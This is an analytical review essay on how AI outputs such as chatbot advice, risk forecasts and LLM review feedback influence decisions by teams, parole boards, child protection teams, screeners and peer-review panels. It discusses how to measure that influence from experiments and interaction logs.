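In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) asked 215 students in Germany to act in teams as airline selection committees, each choosing one of four pilots. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Every student received only part of this information, chosen so that most would favour one of the weaker candidates. They spent ten minutes memorising it, then gave their preference in a questionnaire. This served as a sealed pre-vote, recorded before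 any discussion and hidden from the other members. The teams then talked face to face for up to half an hour, mostly on camera.

The 81 teams worked in three set-ups. In the first, three students decided without AI. In the second, three students could question Alex, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alex had all the facts about every candidate. In the third, two students worked with a version of Alex that had only the facts a third student would have received. The students knew that Alex had useful information but not how much.

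| | No AI | Alex with all facts | Alex with some facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Facts held by only one student that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |

Teams with the fully informed chatbot, Alex, chose the best candidate 40 percentage points more often than teams without AI, which is a large effect. The pre-votes help explain the difference. Six of the seven successful teams without AI had a member who favoured the best candidate from the start, whereas success with the fully informed Alex didn't depend on having such a member.

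It's less clear how much of the effect is due to AI. A printed sheet with all the facts might have helped just as much, but no team received one. Twenty-two of the 28 teams got Alex to list all its information, and 18 of those chose correctly, compared with one of the other six. The teams decided what to ask, so careful teams may have been more likely both to get the list and to choose correctly. Still, the results suggest that the list mattered at least as much as the recommendation.

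The partly informed chatbot changed the discussion but did not improve the choice. Students in these teams mentioned or repeated about twice as many facts per person as those without AI, partly because only two students were talking. They questioned Alex more and trusted it less. All eight teams that chose correctly had a member who had preferred the best candidate beforehand.

This version of Alex may have influenced teams without changing their success rate, by moving some from one weaker candidate to another. It recommended one of the three weaker candidates, and 41% of the filmed teams chose that candidate. Without AI, 72% of teams chose a weaker candidate. If those teams had split evenly among the three, each would have received 24% of all teams' choices. The 41% represents just nine teams, so this influence is only a possibility.

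Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, studied AI as a facilitator that gives no recommendation. They asked 281 groups of five online participants to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member's information favoured Myloria, but the combined facts favoured Eldoron. The groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice in a text chat. Some had no help, some saw a one-time reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o in that role. The facilitators knew nothing about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, usually to draw out a particular member or to sum up the pros and cons.

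Groups with GPT-4o mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups without help. The human facilitators had no significant effect on the number of facts mentioned. But the groups' choices didn't differ significantly between the four arms, and 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without help.

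The facilitator clearly influenced what people talked about, but the study detected no influence on what they chose. It could have missed one, because Alsobay and colleagues planned the study's size around the number of facts rather than the choice. A rough calculation from the 70 groups in each of the two arms puts GPT-4o's effect on choosing Eldoron between a decrease of 23 percentage points and an increase of six, so a large improvement looks unlikely but moderate harm remains possible.

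They also worked out what each group would have chosen if it had counted the good and bad points raised in its own discussion. Eldoron would have won in 60% of the unassisted groups and 63% of those with GPT-4o. The extra facts would have made little difference even if groups had weighed them perfectly, so counting the facts an AI system brings into a meeting would have overstated this facilitator's success. Most of the loss came after the facts had been raised, when groups gave facts about Myloria nearly twice as much weight as facts about Eldoron.

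### An AI member with a vote

An AI system can also affect a decision while adding little to the discussion. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) formed ten committees, each with two English teachers from China and an AI member called AESER. Each committee ranked three school essays, and AESER's vote counted as much as each teacher's. A trained model scored the essays and picked out sentences to justify the scores. A hidden researcher decided when AESER spoke and which of its prepared types of answer it gave. The members first ranked the essays on their own, then shared their rankings, discussed them in a video call and voted.

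Nine of the ten committees ended with the ranking that AESER had proposed at the start, but this result alone overstates AESER's influence. Nine of the 20 teachers had independently arrived at the same ranking, one in each of seven committees and both in an eighth. AESER's ranking therefore had at least two of the three votes in eight committees before discussion began.

In the seven divided committees, the two teachers disagreed, so one side had a majority only because AESER could vote. This made AESER pivotal even if it persuaded nobody. The study had no committees made up of teachers alone, so it is unknown how the teachers would have settled their disagreement without AESER.

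Seven of the 11 teachers who first disagreed with AESER later adopted its ranking. They often said that the other teacher convinced them. Another teacher, who moved closer to AESER's ranking, recalled that she still disagreed after her colleague spoke. She began to doubt herself when she saw that the AI had reached the same result as her colleague. If her account is right, the colleague's arguments weren't enough to change her mind without AESER's support. A transcript would mainly show one teacher persuading another, since AESER said little and one participant felt it had "no presence" in the discussion.

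In the tenth committee, the teachers changed AESER's ranking instead. Zheng and colleagues had allowed AESER to offer a change if its model had low confidence in how it ranked two essays and both teachers disagreed with it. The teachers wanted a different order, AESER adopted it, and the vote was unanimous. An agreement rate based on final votes would count this as a perfect match between AESER and the committee, so measuring AESER's influence requires keeping its first ranking separate from the one it finally voted for.

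### Answers before and after the advice

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues recorded answers at more stages. Master's students in Italy solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 and wrong on six. Twenty-two worked alone with the chatbot and the rest in teams of four. The paper reports six teams, but its figures fit seven: three that saw the advice before discussing the puzzle and four that discussed it first. All participants first answered each puzzle privately.

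The four teams that discussed first gave a total of 76 team answers. Combining their members' private answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors. After a minute of discussion, the teams made 32 errors, six fewer. They then saw the chatbot's advice, had another minute to talk and finished with 19 errors, a further drop of 13. The larger drop in the stage with the advice is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that deliberation with peers is the most powerful booster of human performance, although the extra minute of discussion may explain some of that drop.

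Natali and colleagues also report that bad advice misled team members less than it misled people working alone, whereas Chiang and colleagues found more over-reliance in groups. But Natali and colleagues count only correct first answers that became wrong after wrong advice, while Chiang and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, count every answer that matches a wrong prediction.

The tasks differ too. Someone who sees why an answer to a logic puzzle is wrong can usually show the others, but people discussing a defendant in a chatroom can't prove that he or she won't reoffend. It is reasonable to expect discussion to protect better against bad advice when members can check the answer. Grant and parole decisions are probably closer to the COMPAS task in this respect. However, the puzzle experiment had only seven teams, so it is weak evidence about groups in general.

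The order of advice and discussion may also matter. Teams that talked first were less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to hold on to a wrong answer when the advice was right. They finished with 75% of answers correct, against 79% for teams that saw the advice first. One group had only three teams and the other four, too few to establish which order is better, and the teams that saw the advice first also had twice as long to discuss it.

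### Agents that argue against the majority

Some researchers give an AI agent the job of disagreeing. Alsobay and colleagues mention an experiment, also by Chiang and others, in which a language model played devil's advocate in groups of two or three people. Such an agent needs a measure of success other than the agreement rate. A group may check its objection to the majority view and sensibly keep its decision, in which case the agreement rate would be zero even though the agent did its job.

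A better method is to compare members' sealed pre-votes with the final decision in groups with and without the agent. If discussion overturns the initial majority in 10% of cases without the agent and 25% with it, the agent raises the reversal rate by 15 percentage points. Whether this is good depends on how many of the overturned majorities were right.

AESER played a mild version of this role. It listed the points on which its scores differed from a teacher's and asked about one of them when the conversation paused. Twelve of the 20 teachers said they valued its questions for making them reflect. One re-read an essay after a question from AESER, although she was very confident in her scores. But teachers can reconsider a score without changing it, and there were no committees in which AESER stayed silent, so the effect of its questions on the rankings remains unknown.

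### What laboratory groups lack

The experiments differ in how well they separate the effect of AI from everything else that happens in a group:

| Experiment | Groups without AI | Members' own answers recorded first | Form of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | No | No | Text chat |
| Zercher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Face to face |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Yes | No | Text chat |
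| Zheng and colleagues | No | Yes | Video call |
| Natali and colleagues | No | Yes | Face to face |

In all five experiments, the members talked where researchers could see or hear them. They had no chance to talk off the record, such as in a pre-meeting, in a corridor or by phone the evening before. The experiments therefore can't show whether such discussion strengthens or weakens an AI output's influence.

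The groups also had little reason to talk outside the experiments. Chiang and colleagues kept their participants anonymous behind animal avatars, and those in the city experiment knew one another only by colours such as Red and Blue. They had no shared past and no later meeting where they could return a favour. A wrong answer cost 40 cents in the COMPAS experiment and a bonus of €3 per person in the pilot selection. It's easy to follow the machine's advice when nobody's freedom or career depends on the result. Members of a real parole board might be less willing to rely on a score, or more willing because they could blame it later.

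Every group saw its AI output together, and Alsobay and colleagues disabled copying so that participants couldn't easily paste their facts into another AI system. The experiments therefore test AI as a document shared with the whole group or as a participant whose contributions everyone sees. They provide little evidence about members who privately consult a chatbot and present the result as their own opinion.

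The AI systems were also limited. COMPAS gave only a prediction, and AESER relied on templates and couldn't follow an argument. A system that can answer objections might persuade more people, or give them more chances to catch its mistakes.

Status may be the most important omission. The teachers who worked with AESER said that meetings with their usual colleagues were very different. One estimated that experienced senior teachers' statements carried "probably above 90%" of the weight in the final decision. On such a committee, the AI output's effect on the decision would depend heavily on whose view it changed. Another teacher said she went along with her seniors even when she disagreed, then added her own views when she gave the students their results.

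## Field and natural experiments on real panels

Real panels have the high stakes, senior colleagues and private conversations that laboratory groups lack. But organisations seldom let researchers withhold an AI output from a panel that is deciding real cases, so some of the most useful evidence comes from accidents. One happened in Pennsylvania in 2012, when the state's parole board began to receive machine-learning forecasts and some arrived too late for the hearing.

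### A parole board's late forecasts

*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluates an early use of machine learning by a committee, Pennsylvania's parole board. The state's governor ordered a review of the parole system in 2008, after two parolees had shot and killed two police officers. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, later paid for a new forecasting tool, which Berk helped to develop.

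The algorithm was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that differ partly by chance and vote on each case. For each inmate, it forecast an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. It also rated the reliability of each forecast as low, medium or high. Reliability meant how consistently the algorithm reached the same forecast for an inmate despite its random element, so a highly reliable forecast could still be wrong.

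Of the inmates the board released after their first hearing, 58% had a new arrest within two years. Berk projected that this would fall to about 27% if the board released only people with a forecast of no arrest. But members received the forecasts alongside the usual file, which already held older risk scores and reports on conduct in prison, and they could weigh everything as they saw fit.

The state phased in the forecasts between July and December 2012. For some inmates, the necessary data weren't ready by the parole interview, so the forecast came afterwards. These late forecasts serve as withheld outputs, because the algorithm produced them but the board decided without them.

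Berk concentrates on 14,283 inmates who had served their minimum sentence and were up for parole for the first time. The board paroled 62% of those whose forecast came late and 58% of those whose forecast it could see. This comparison alone is a poor measure of influence, since forecasts can push the board towards releasing some inmates and away from releasing others. Looking at each type of forecast separately is more informative. The figures below cover only high-reliability forecasts for inmates without the "violent indicator", a flag for people serving a sentence for a violent offence.

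| Forecast | Paroled when the forecast came late | Paroled when the board could see it |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% |
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% |

The middle column shows that decisions can agree with forecasts that did not influence them. The board paroled 70% of inmates with a forecast of no arrest and 54% of those with a forecast of arrest for a violent crime, although no member had seen the forecasts. The algorithm and the board used much the same information, so they tended to favour the same people.

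When the board could see the forecasts, this gap grew from 16 percentage points to 34. The 18-point increase is an estimate of how far seeing the forecasts moved the board's decisions towards them. Using the right-hand column alone would overstate this effect, because almost half of the 34-point gap existed without the forecasts. Most of the increase came from inmates with a forecast of violent arrest, whose chance of parole fell by 15 points.

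The same subtraction for the other inmates gives a less tidy picture:

| Inmates | Reliability of forecast | Gap when late | Gap when visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | High | 16 | 34 | +18 |
| Not flagged | Medium | 15 | 18 | +3 |
| Not flagged | Low | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Flagged as violent | High | 18 | 19 | +1 |
| Flagged as violent | Medium | −5 | 18 | +23 |
| Flagged as violent | Low | −6 | 1 | +7 |

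Berk published the parole rates but not these gaps, which come from subtracting one rate from another. He doesn't say how many inmates each rate covers, so the gaps have no standard errors. As a rough guide, the 18-point change would be more than twice its standard error if each of the four rates behind it covered at least 110 inmates. Most of them probably did, but there may have been few inmates without a violent conviction who had a highly reliable forecast of violence.

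Among unflagged inmates, the change shrinks as reliability falls, as we'd expect if members paid attention to the reliability rating. Among flagged inmates, the gap barely moved for high-reliability forecasts and moved most, by 23 points, for medium ones. It's hard to see why members would follow the medium forecasts and ignore the better ones. The 23-point change arises partly because the board had paroled 61% of flagged inmates with a late, medium-reliability forecast of violence, compared with 56% when the late forecast was no arrest. This looks like noise in a small group.

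Flagged and unflagged inmates may plausibly differ at high reliability because a forecast of violence is new information about someone serving time for, say, burglary, but adds little to the file of someone serving time for robbery. But this explanation comes after the fact, and the medium-reliability figures don't fit it.

### Were the two groups of inmates alike?

The comparison works only if the reason a forecast came late had nothing to do with the inmate. Berk checked this across all 35,842 cases from the introductory period, including repeat hearings. Inmates whose forecasts were visible and those whose forecasts came late had nearly the same average score on the board's standard risk interview (27.2 and 27.1) and the same average age at first arrest.

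The violent indicator was the clear exception. It applied to 54% of inmates with visible forecasts and 34% of those with late ones, because staff had given priority to violent offenders when they introduced the tool. The board granted parole to 52% of flagged inmates and 62% of others, so the imbalance could by itself lower the parole rate by about two points:

(0.54 − 0.34) × (62 − 52) = 2 points

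That is half of the overall drop from 62% to 58%. Berk reports flagged and unflagged inmates separately, which deals with this problem. Some of the other differences are not negligible, though he regards them as minor. Inmates with late forecasts had more earlier convictions on average (5.3, compared with 3.8 for the rest) and shorter sentences. A difference would cancel out of the gaps in the second table if it reduced the chance of parole equally for everyone on one side of the comparison, but not if it mattered more for inmates with a forecast of violence.

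Berk finds no evidence that overall patterns of release changed during these months. Inmates with a forecast of no arrest usually had the best chance of parole whether or not the board saw the forecast, and he thinks experienced members largely carried on as before. But the gap in parole rates between forecasts can double without changing their order, as happened for unflagged inmates with high-reliability forecasts. The most defensible reading is that high-reliability forecasts of violence probably led the board to deny parole to some unflagged inmates it would otherwise have released, and that the study can't establish much influence beyond this group.

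### The projected reversals

A second analysis seems to show much more influence. Berk built a statistical model of the board's decisions in cases where it could see the forecasts, then applied the model to 5,153 inmates whose forecasts came late. The model projected that the board, had it seen the forecasts, would have refused 17% of the people it paroled and released 48% of those it refused. With a parole rate of 62%, this means different decisions in 29% of cases:

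0.62 × 0.17 + 0.38 × 0.48 = 0.29

However, Berk reports that his models classified the board's decisions correctly only about 70% of the time. They would misclassify about 30% of decisions even if the forecasts changed nothing, so these errors could account for all the projected reversals.

The direction of the reversals is suspect too. The model predicts release for 70% of these inmates (0.62 × 0.83 + 0.38 × 0.48), whereas the board released 58% when it actually had the forecasts. The model evidently overpredicts release, which would explain why so many refusals become paroles in its predictions. Berk warns against taking the percentages literally but still infers that the board might well have decided differently for a substantial number of inmates, and the calculation doesn't support even this cautious inference. A fairer test would be to build a second model from the cases with late forecasts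 and compare the two models' predictions for the same inmates.

He also found that adding the forecasts to a model of the board's decisions didn't make the model more accurate. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts had no influence, because the algorithm computed them largely from information already in the model.

### Talk about the forecasts

Berk doubts that the information in the forecasts would have been the only cause of any change. Before and during their introduction, the board heard a good deal about why it needed forecasts and how to use them. He suggests that these discussions may have led members to look more closely at inmates who lacked the usual signs of violence, and to distinguish between people likely to commit nonviolent crimes and people likely to commit none. The journal version, *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions*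 (2017), adds that board members had helped design the tool by deciding which crimes counted as violent and how to weigh different kinds of error, so they had presumably been discussing risk in these terms well before the first forecast arrived.

Such talk is a problem for the comparison with withheld outputs, because the same board also decided the cases with late forecasts. Suppose the discussions made members refuse parole to an extra 10% of unflagged inmates who looked dangerous, and a visible forecast of violence added another 15%. The comparison would show only the 15 points, because the 10 points would be present in both groups of cases. It measures the influence of seeing a forecast in a particular case, which may be much smaller than the influence of giving the board forecasts at all.

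The study also treats the board as if it were one person. Berk doesn't say how many members voted on each case, how they voted or what majority they needed. The forecasts may have swayed many members or just a few pivotal ones. If the board used larger panels for violent offenders, even the difference between flagged and unflagged inmates could be partly due to the decision rule.

Later arrests provide indirect evidence. Among 10,381 inmates released between 2011 and 2013, the odds of a violent arrest under supervision, compared with no arrest, fell by about a third once the forecasts were available for most hearings, and the odds of a nonviolent arrest fell by about a fifth. Applied to the odds just before the change, these reductions correspond to a drop in the share of parolees with a new arrest from roughly 35% to 30%.

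That is a large effect for a board that supposedly changed little. With about 60 releases per 100 hearings, it means three fewer parolees with a new arrest per 100 hearings. If the board did this by releasing people with a 20% risk of arrest instead of people with a 50% risk, it would have needed ten such swaps, or twenty changed decisions per 100 hearings. Berk points out that the arrest data cover a longer period, after the forecasts had become routine, so the forecasts' influence may have grown. But something else may also have changed at the same time. Berk knew of no such event when he wrote the working paper, but he notes in the journal version that a reviewer raised the possible effect of a separate reform, the Justice Reinvestment Initiative.

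### Child protection teams with and without a score

A randomised trial in child protection comes closer to a proper experiment on a real committee. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a US county where three or four teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to go through reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, the teams could look up an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 for a random set of reported families. The score predicted how likely the authorities were to take a child into foster care within two years. Looking it up was voluntary, and the teams did so in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

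Children in the group where teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills found that these teams had shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, without simply following the score. Access didn't change the overall share of families that the teams investigated, and they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores, so a study of agreement rates could easily have concluded that they ignored the tool.

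To understand how the score could do this when the teams didn't follow it, Grimon and Mills compared meeting notes between the two groups of families. One member types the main points into a shared document during each meeting. When the teams had access to the score, they wrote more about matters the algorithm didn't cover, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The score summarised a family's history with the agency, so the teams may have spent less effort searching old records and more on the new allegation. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

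Since chance determined which families had a score available, the difference in the notes is good evidence that the score changed what teams discussed. It is less certain that the change in discussion produced the better decisions. The notes include only what somebody chose to type, so they would miss a conversation between two workers on the way to the meeting. As in Pennsylvania, workers could also apply what they learnt from one case to later ones, including those of families without a score, which would make the measured effect too small.

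The trial compares decisions made with and without the AI output, a comparison that Chiang and colleagues' laboratory groups lacked, and it measures an outcome that matters. It also shows that an AI output can influence a committee without bringing its decisions closer to that output. If the teams had treated a high score as a reason to check whether a family's situation had recently improved, the score would have led them not to investigate some high-scoring families.

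### Judges and screeners who decide alone

The child protection trial has a similar design to the Wisconsin bail trial, in which the case number determined whether a judge saw a risk assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the bail trial as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The judge received risk scores and a recommendation, which came from a fixed formula that combined the scores with local considerations such as the jurisdiction's resources. The trial therefore measures the combined influence of the scores and the recommendation, and can't separate the two.

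The study had no cases in which the algorithm decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to use its data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm and the algorithm alone. An overseer might want the same comparison for a parole board. However, the study included only one judge, so it is unclear how far the results apply to others, and it does not show how members of a panel pass on or dismiss a recommendation.

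Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested many more people on the same cases. In their experiment, 72 experts and 156 other screeners, mostly students, decided which of 48 entries to a health equity competition should go forward. The entries came from the 531 received by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. GPT-4 had recommended passing 20 and rejecting 28. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with reasons.

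The screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation 54% of the time when they couldn't see it, 73% when they could, and 75% when it came with reasons. The recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 20 points. Its effect on the share of entries that screeners passed depended on what GPT-4 had recommended and why:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Hidden | Shown | Shown with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
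| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion, such as having no prototype | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement, such as overall quality | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The reasons made a clear difference only on matters of judgement, where screeners working without GPT-4's help had disagreed with it most. Experts and other screeners responded in broadly similar ways. More influence didn't lead to better choices, as outside judges found that screeners who saw the recommendation alone chose better entries than those who saw no recommendation or those who also saw reasons.

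Two features of the design affect what these numbers mean. GPT-4 gave each entry a confidence score on every criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark at 75% because MIT Solve wanted to remove more than half of the entries. A lower mark would have produced fewer rejections for screeners to follow. Screeners who received no recommendation could also open an AI-generated summary of each entry, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a recommendation when a summary is already available.

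The screeners worked alone. In MIT Solve's normal process, two people judge each entry separately and meet if they disagree. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejection on a matter of judgement, and two independent screeners each pass the entry with the probabilities in the table:

| | Both pass it | They disagree | Both reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Shown with reasons | 20% | 49% | 31% |

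Showing GPT-4's recommendation and reasons would make joint rejections about five times as common, but it would also send half of these entries to a meeting. The experiment doesn't show what would happen in those meetings. A screener who still liked the entry might persuade the other, or both might defer to GPT-4, as some of the laboratory groups did with COMPAS.

At the Spanish foundation "la Caixa", language models flag weak proposals for removal, and reviewers can only rescue proposals that the models have flagged. The number they rescue measures how often they disagree with the models, but not how many proposals they would have removed without the flag. If the foundation sent some flagged proposals straight to the later panel without telling anyone about the flag, it could see how many of them the panel would fund.

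### AI in peer review

Academic conferences are convenient for studying panels because they decide thousands of cases at a time. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, about four reviewers score each paper and discuss it with its authors. A more senior "area chair" then recommends acceptance or rejection. The final decision depends heavily on chance. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 test at a similar conference in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers.

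Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025. An AI system read each selected review an hour after the reviewer submitted it and privately suggested improvements, for instance where a criticism was vague or the paper already answered the reviewer's question. It didn't see the reviewer's scores and gave no opinion on whether the conference should accept the paper. Of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

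That comparison somewhat overstates the effect. Of the 22,467 reviews the trial selected, about 3,500 received no suggestions, mostly because the system classified them as already good enough. If reviewers revised these at the same rate as the control group, the revision rate for all selected reviews was about 24%, and the effect was 14 or 15 points rather than 17.

The AI system looks far more influential when judged by a log of revised reviews than by the conference's decisions. Selected reviews grew by 14 words more than the others. During the review period, 8.1% of the reviewers who received suggestions changed a score, against 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores didn't differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. This difference isn't statistically significant, but a modest influence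 on acceptance remains possible, since a rough calculation gives a range from a decrease of 0.3 percentage points to an increase of 3.3.

Some reviewers at ICLR 2024 used AI of their own accord, not as part of such a trial. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews with AI assistance. On a scale from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than other reviews of the same paper.

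To estimate the effect on acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a similar paper that had none, with the same number of reviews and identical scores on all but one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted 8 could match one with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and 4.9 points more likely if their other scores were near the borderline. The larger effect for borderline papers makes sense, since a single review is more likely to change the decision there.

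It's doubtful that AI caused the whole difference. The reviewers who used AI may have been busier, less expert or kinder than the others, and matching the papers doesn't match their reviewers. The effect is also puzzlingly large. If one of four scores rises by 0.14, the average rises by only 0.035. For this to increase acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, a full point on the average score would have to increase it by almost 90. The AI-assisted text may have influenced area chairs apart from the score, or the matched papers may have differed in some other respect. The estimate is imprecise as well, with a plausible range from about 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points.

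The detector also misses some AI use, so the comparison group probably includes papers with AI-assisted reviews. It can't distinguish a reviewer who asked a chatbot to tidy up the English from one who asked it for a verdict. If a reviewer took the verdict from a chatbot but wrote the review without its help, the detector would classify the review as human-written.

### AI in the applications

AI can also influence a panel whose members never use it. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential grant proposals from two large US universities, about 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF). These include rejected proposals, which researchers rarely see.

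The researchers estimated AI use in NIH and NSF grant proposals from the wording of each abstract. To identify words that become more common when AI is involved, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared the two versions. They then compared proposals by the same scientist, so that lasting differences in ability or reputation between scientists couldn't explain the result. At the NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of apparent AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher. At the NSF, there was no significant relationship.

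Qian and colleagues found that the same scientist's proposals resembled recently funded work more closely when they showed more AI use. Rewriting old abstracts with AI barely changed how closely they resembled funded work, so the resemblance seems to lie in the ideas as well as the wording. The researchers call their results correlations. AI may have steered scientists towards conventional ideas, but they point out that scientists may instead turn to AI for projects that are already safe and close to what the agency likes. The title of Northwestern University's announcement, *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, is therefore bolder than the evidence allows.

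The data also don't show where in the NIH's process the advantage arose. Reviewers may have given better scores to clearer or more familiar proposals, or the staff who then make funding recommendations may have preferred them. In Northwestern University's account, Qian suggests, while describing this as speculation, that reviewers may reward projects that are sure to produce several publications, and that AI helps applicants write proposals that fit this template.

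Even if AI did cause the four-point advantage, the NIH wouldn't necessarily fund four more proposals in every hundred if all applicants used it. The agency has a limited budget, so applicants gain largely at each other's expense, and the advantage might disappear. The NIH said in 2025 that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's own work, but a panel can't easily tell which ones those are. Even a complete record of panel members' AI use would miss the influence of applicants' AI use, which was already in the text when the panel began to read.

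## What interaction logs record and what they miss

Few committees will take part in a randomised trial, but many already produce interaction logs. Suppose a hiring panel of five uses software that recommends whether to interview each applicant. The software's log might include the prompts members typed, the outputs they received, when each member opened a recommendation, how long the page stayed open, members' edits to AI drafts, the reasons they gave for overriding a recommendation, and their votes.

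Even a log this detailed can omit things members saw. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that chatbot users chose to share publicly, points out that standard logs often leave out the visible reasoning and source links shown with an answer. If a member turned against an applicant because of a linked news story, such a log would contain the AI system's sentence about the applicant but not the link.

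### From opening to influence

Suppose a member opened a recommendation to reject an applicant, and the panel later rejected him. In the simplest case of influence, the member read the recommendation, believed it and repeated it to the others, and this reversed a decision that would otherwise have gone the applicant's way. The records in the log support different parts of this story:

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
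|---|---|---|
| Opening | Opened | Whether the member read it |
| Time on page | Probably read | Whether the member was at the desk |
| Follow-up question about a detail | Read | Whether the answer persuaded the member |
| Edit to an AI draft | Read, and partly accepted as wording | Whether the member had already reached the conclusion |
| Override reason | Rejected, at least officially | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
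| Score changed soon after opening | Possibly believed | Whether something else happened in between |
| Message quoting the output | Repeated to others | Whether any colleague changed their mind |
| Vote | How the member finally voted | Whether the vote would have been different without the output |

If the panel rejects an applicant by three votes to two, the log shows that each of the three votes to reject was pivotal, but not whether the AI's recommendation influenced those votes. Because the votes come after it, readers can easily mistake them for evidence that the recommendation was decisive.

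Override reasons come closest to a record of what members believed. But if the software asks for a reason only when members depart from the recommendation, the log will contain no reasons for the cases in which they followed it, where an analyst would most want them.

An output can also influence a decision without passing through every step. A member may repeat a recommendation to mock it, and a colleague may find it convincing. A member who never opens the output may still know from a red label in the list of applicants that the AI system recommended rejection.

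### What large collections of conversations add

An analyst doesn't necessarily learn more from more conversations. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) looked for evidence that chatbots had persuaded people to buy something or decide against it. He works for Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers, and he began with 317 conversations from its database. In 67 of them, someone wanted help with a purchase, most often a place to stay.

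The chatbot suggested options or places to buy in 52 of the 67. The user wrote again in 23, but in only 18 did they write about the same purchase. Those 18 users sent 47 further messages, but no user reported a purchase, committed to one or gave up on the idea. One user rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away, but didn't say they had stopped looking.

Tannenbaum distinguishes between the advice, the decision that a user reports and the change that the advice caused. He finds plenty of advice in the conversations but almost nothing about the other two, and he doesn't conclude from this that the chatbots persuaded nobody. The exact shares mean little because the sample is small and far from random, and a single AI assistant classified the conversations without a human check. It is still plausible that people seldom go back to a chatbot to say what they did, and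 a panel member has no more reason to do so than someone booking a hotel.

He contrasts his results with a survey in which 57.5% of US adults who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. The two findings are compatible, because a small chance per conversation adds up. If one conversation in twenty led to a purchase, independently of the others, the share of people with at least one such purchase after 20 conversations would be:

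1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Many members of a board could say that AI has changed their vote at some point, even if it rarely changes a vote in any one meeting.

Much larger studies have the same limitation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) covers millions of conversational turns on four platforms but leaves out effects on users' trust, opinions and behaviour. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, acknowledges in its June 2026 Economic Index report that it had "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and it has started to survey users. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the chatbot provides economic value through decision support. People evidently ask it for help with decisions, but researchers can't tell from the messages how often that help changes a decision.

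*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with Claude for signs that the AI system undermines users' judgement, and rates the potential for this separately from cases in which it seems to have happened. A severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Across types of harm, actual cases were rarer than potential ones. It would help to separate the two in a committee's log as well, because an output that could have misled the panel warrants a closer look but doesn't show that the panel's decision changed.

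### How much influence a log allows

A log can at least limit how much influence is possible. Suppose the hiring panel makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, each with an AI recommendation, and the log shows whether anybody opened it:

| | Decisions | Decisions that match the recommendation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Not opened | 40 | 30 | 75% |

If the log is complete, nobody knew a recommendation that wasn't opened. The AI system therefore changed at most 48 decisions to match its recommendation, because only 48 of the opened cases match. It may have changed none, since the panel might have decided all 48 the same way without it. It may also have pushed the panel away from its recommendation in some of the 12 opened cases that don't match.

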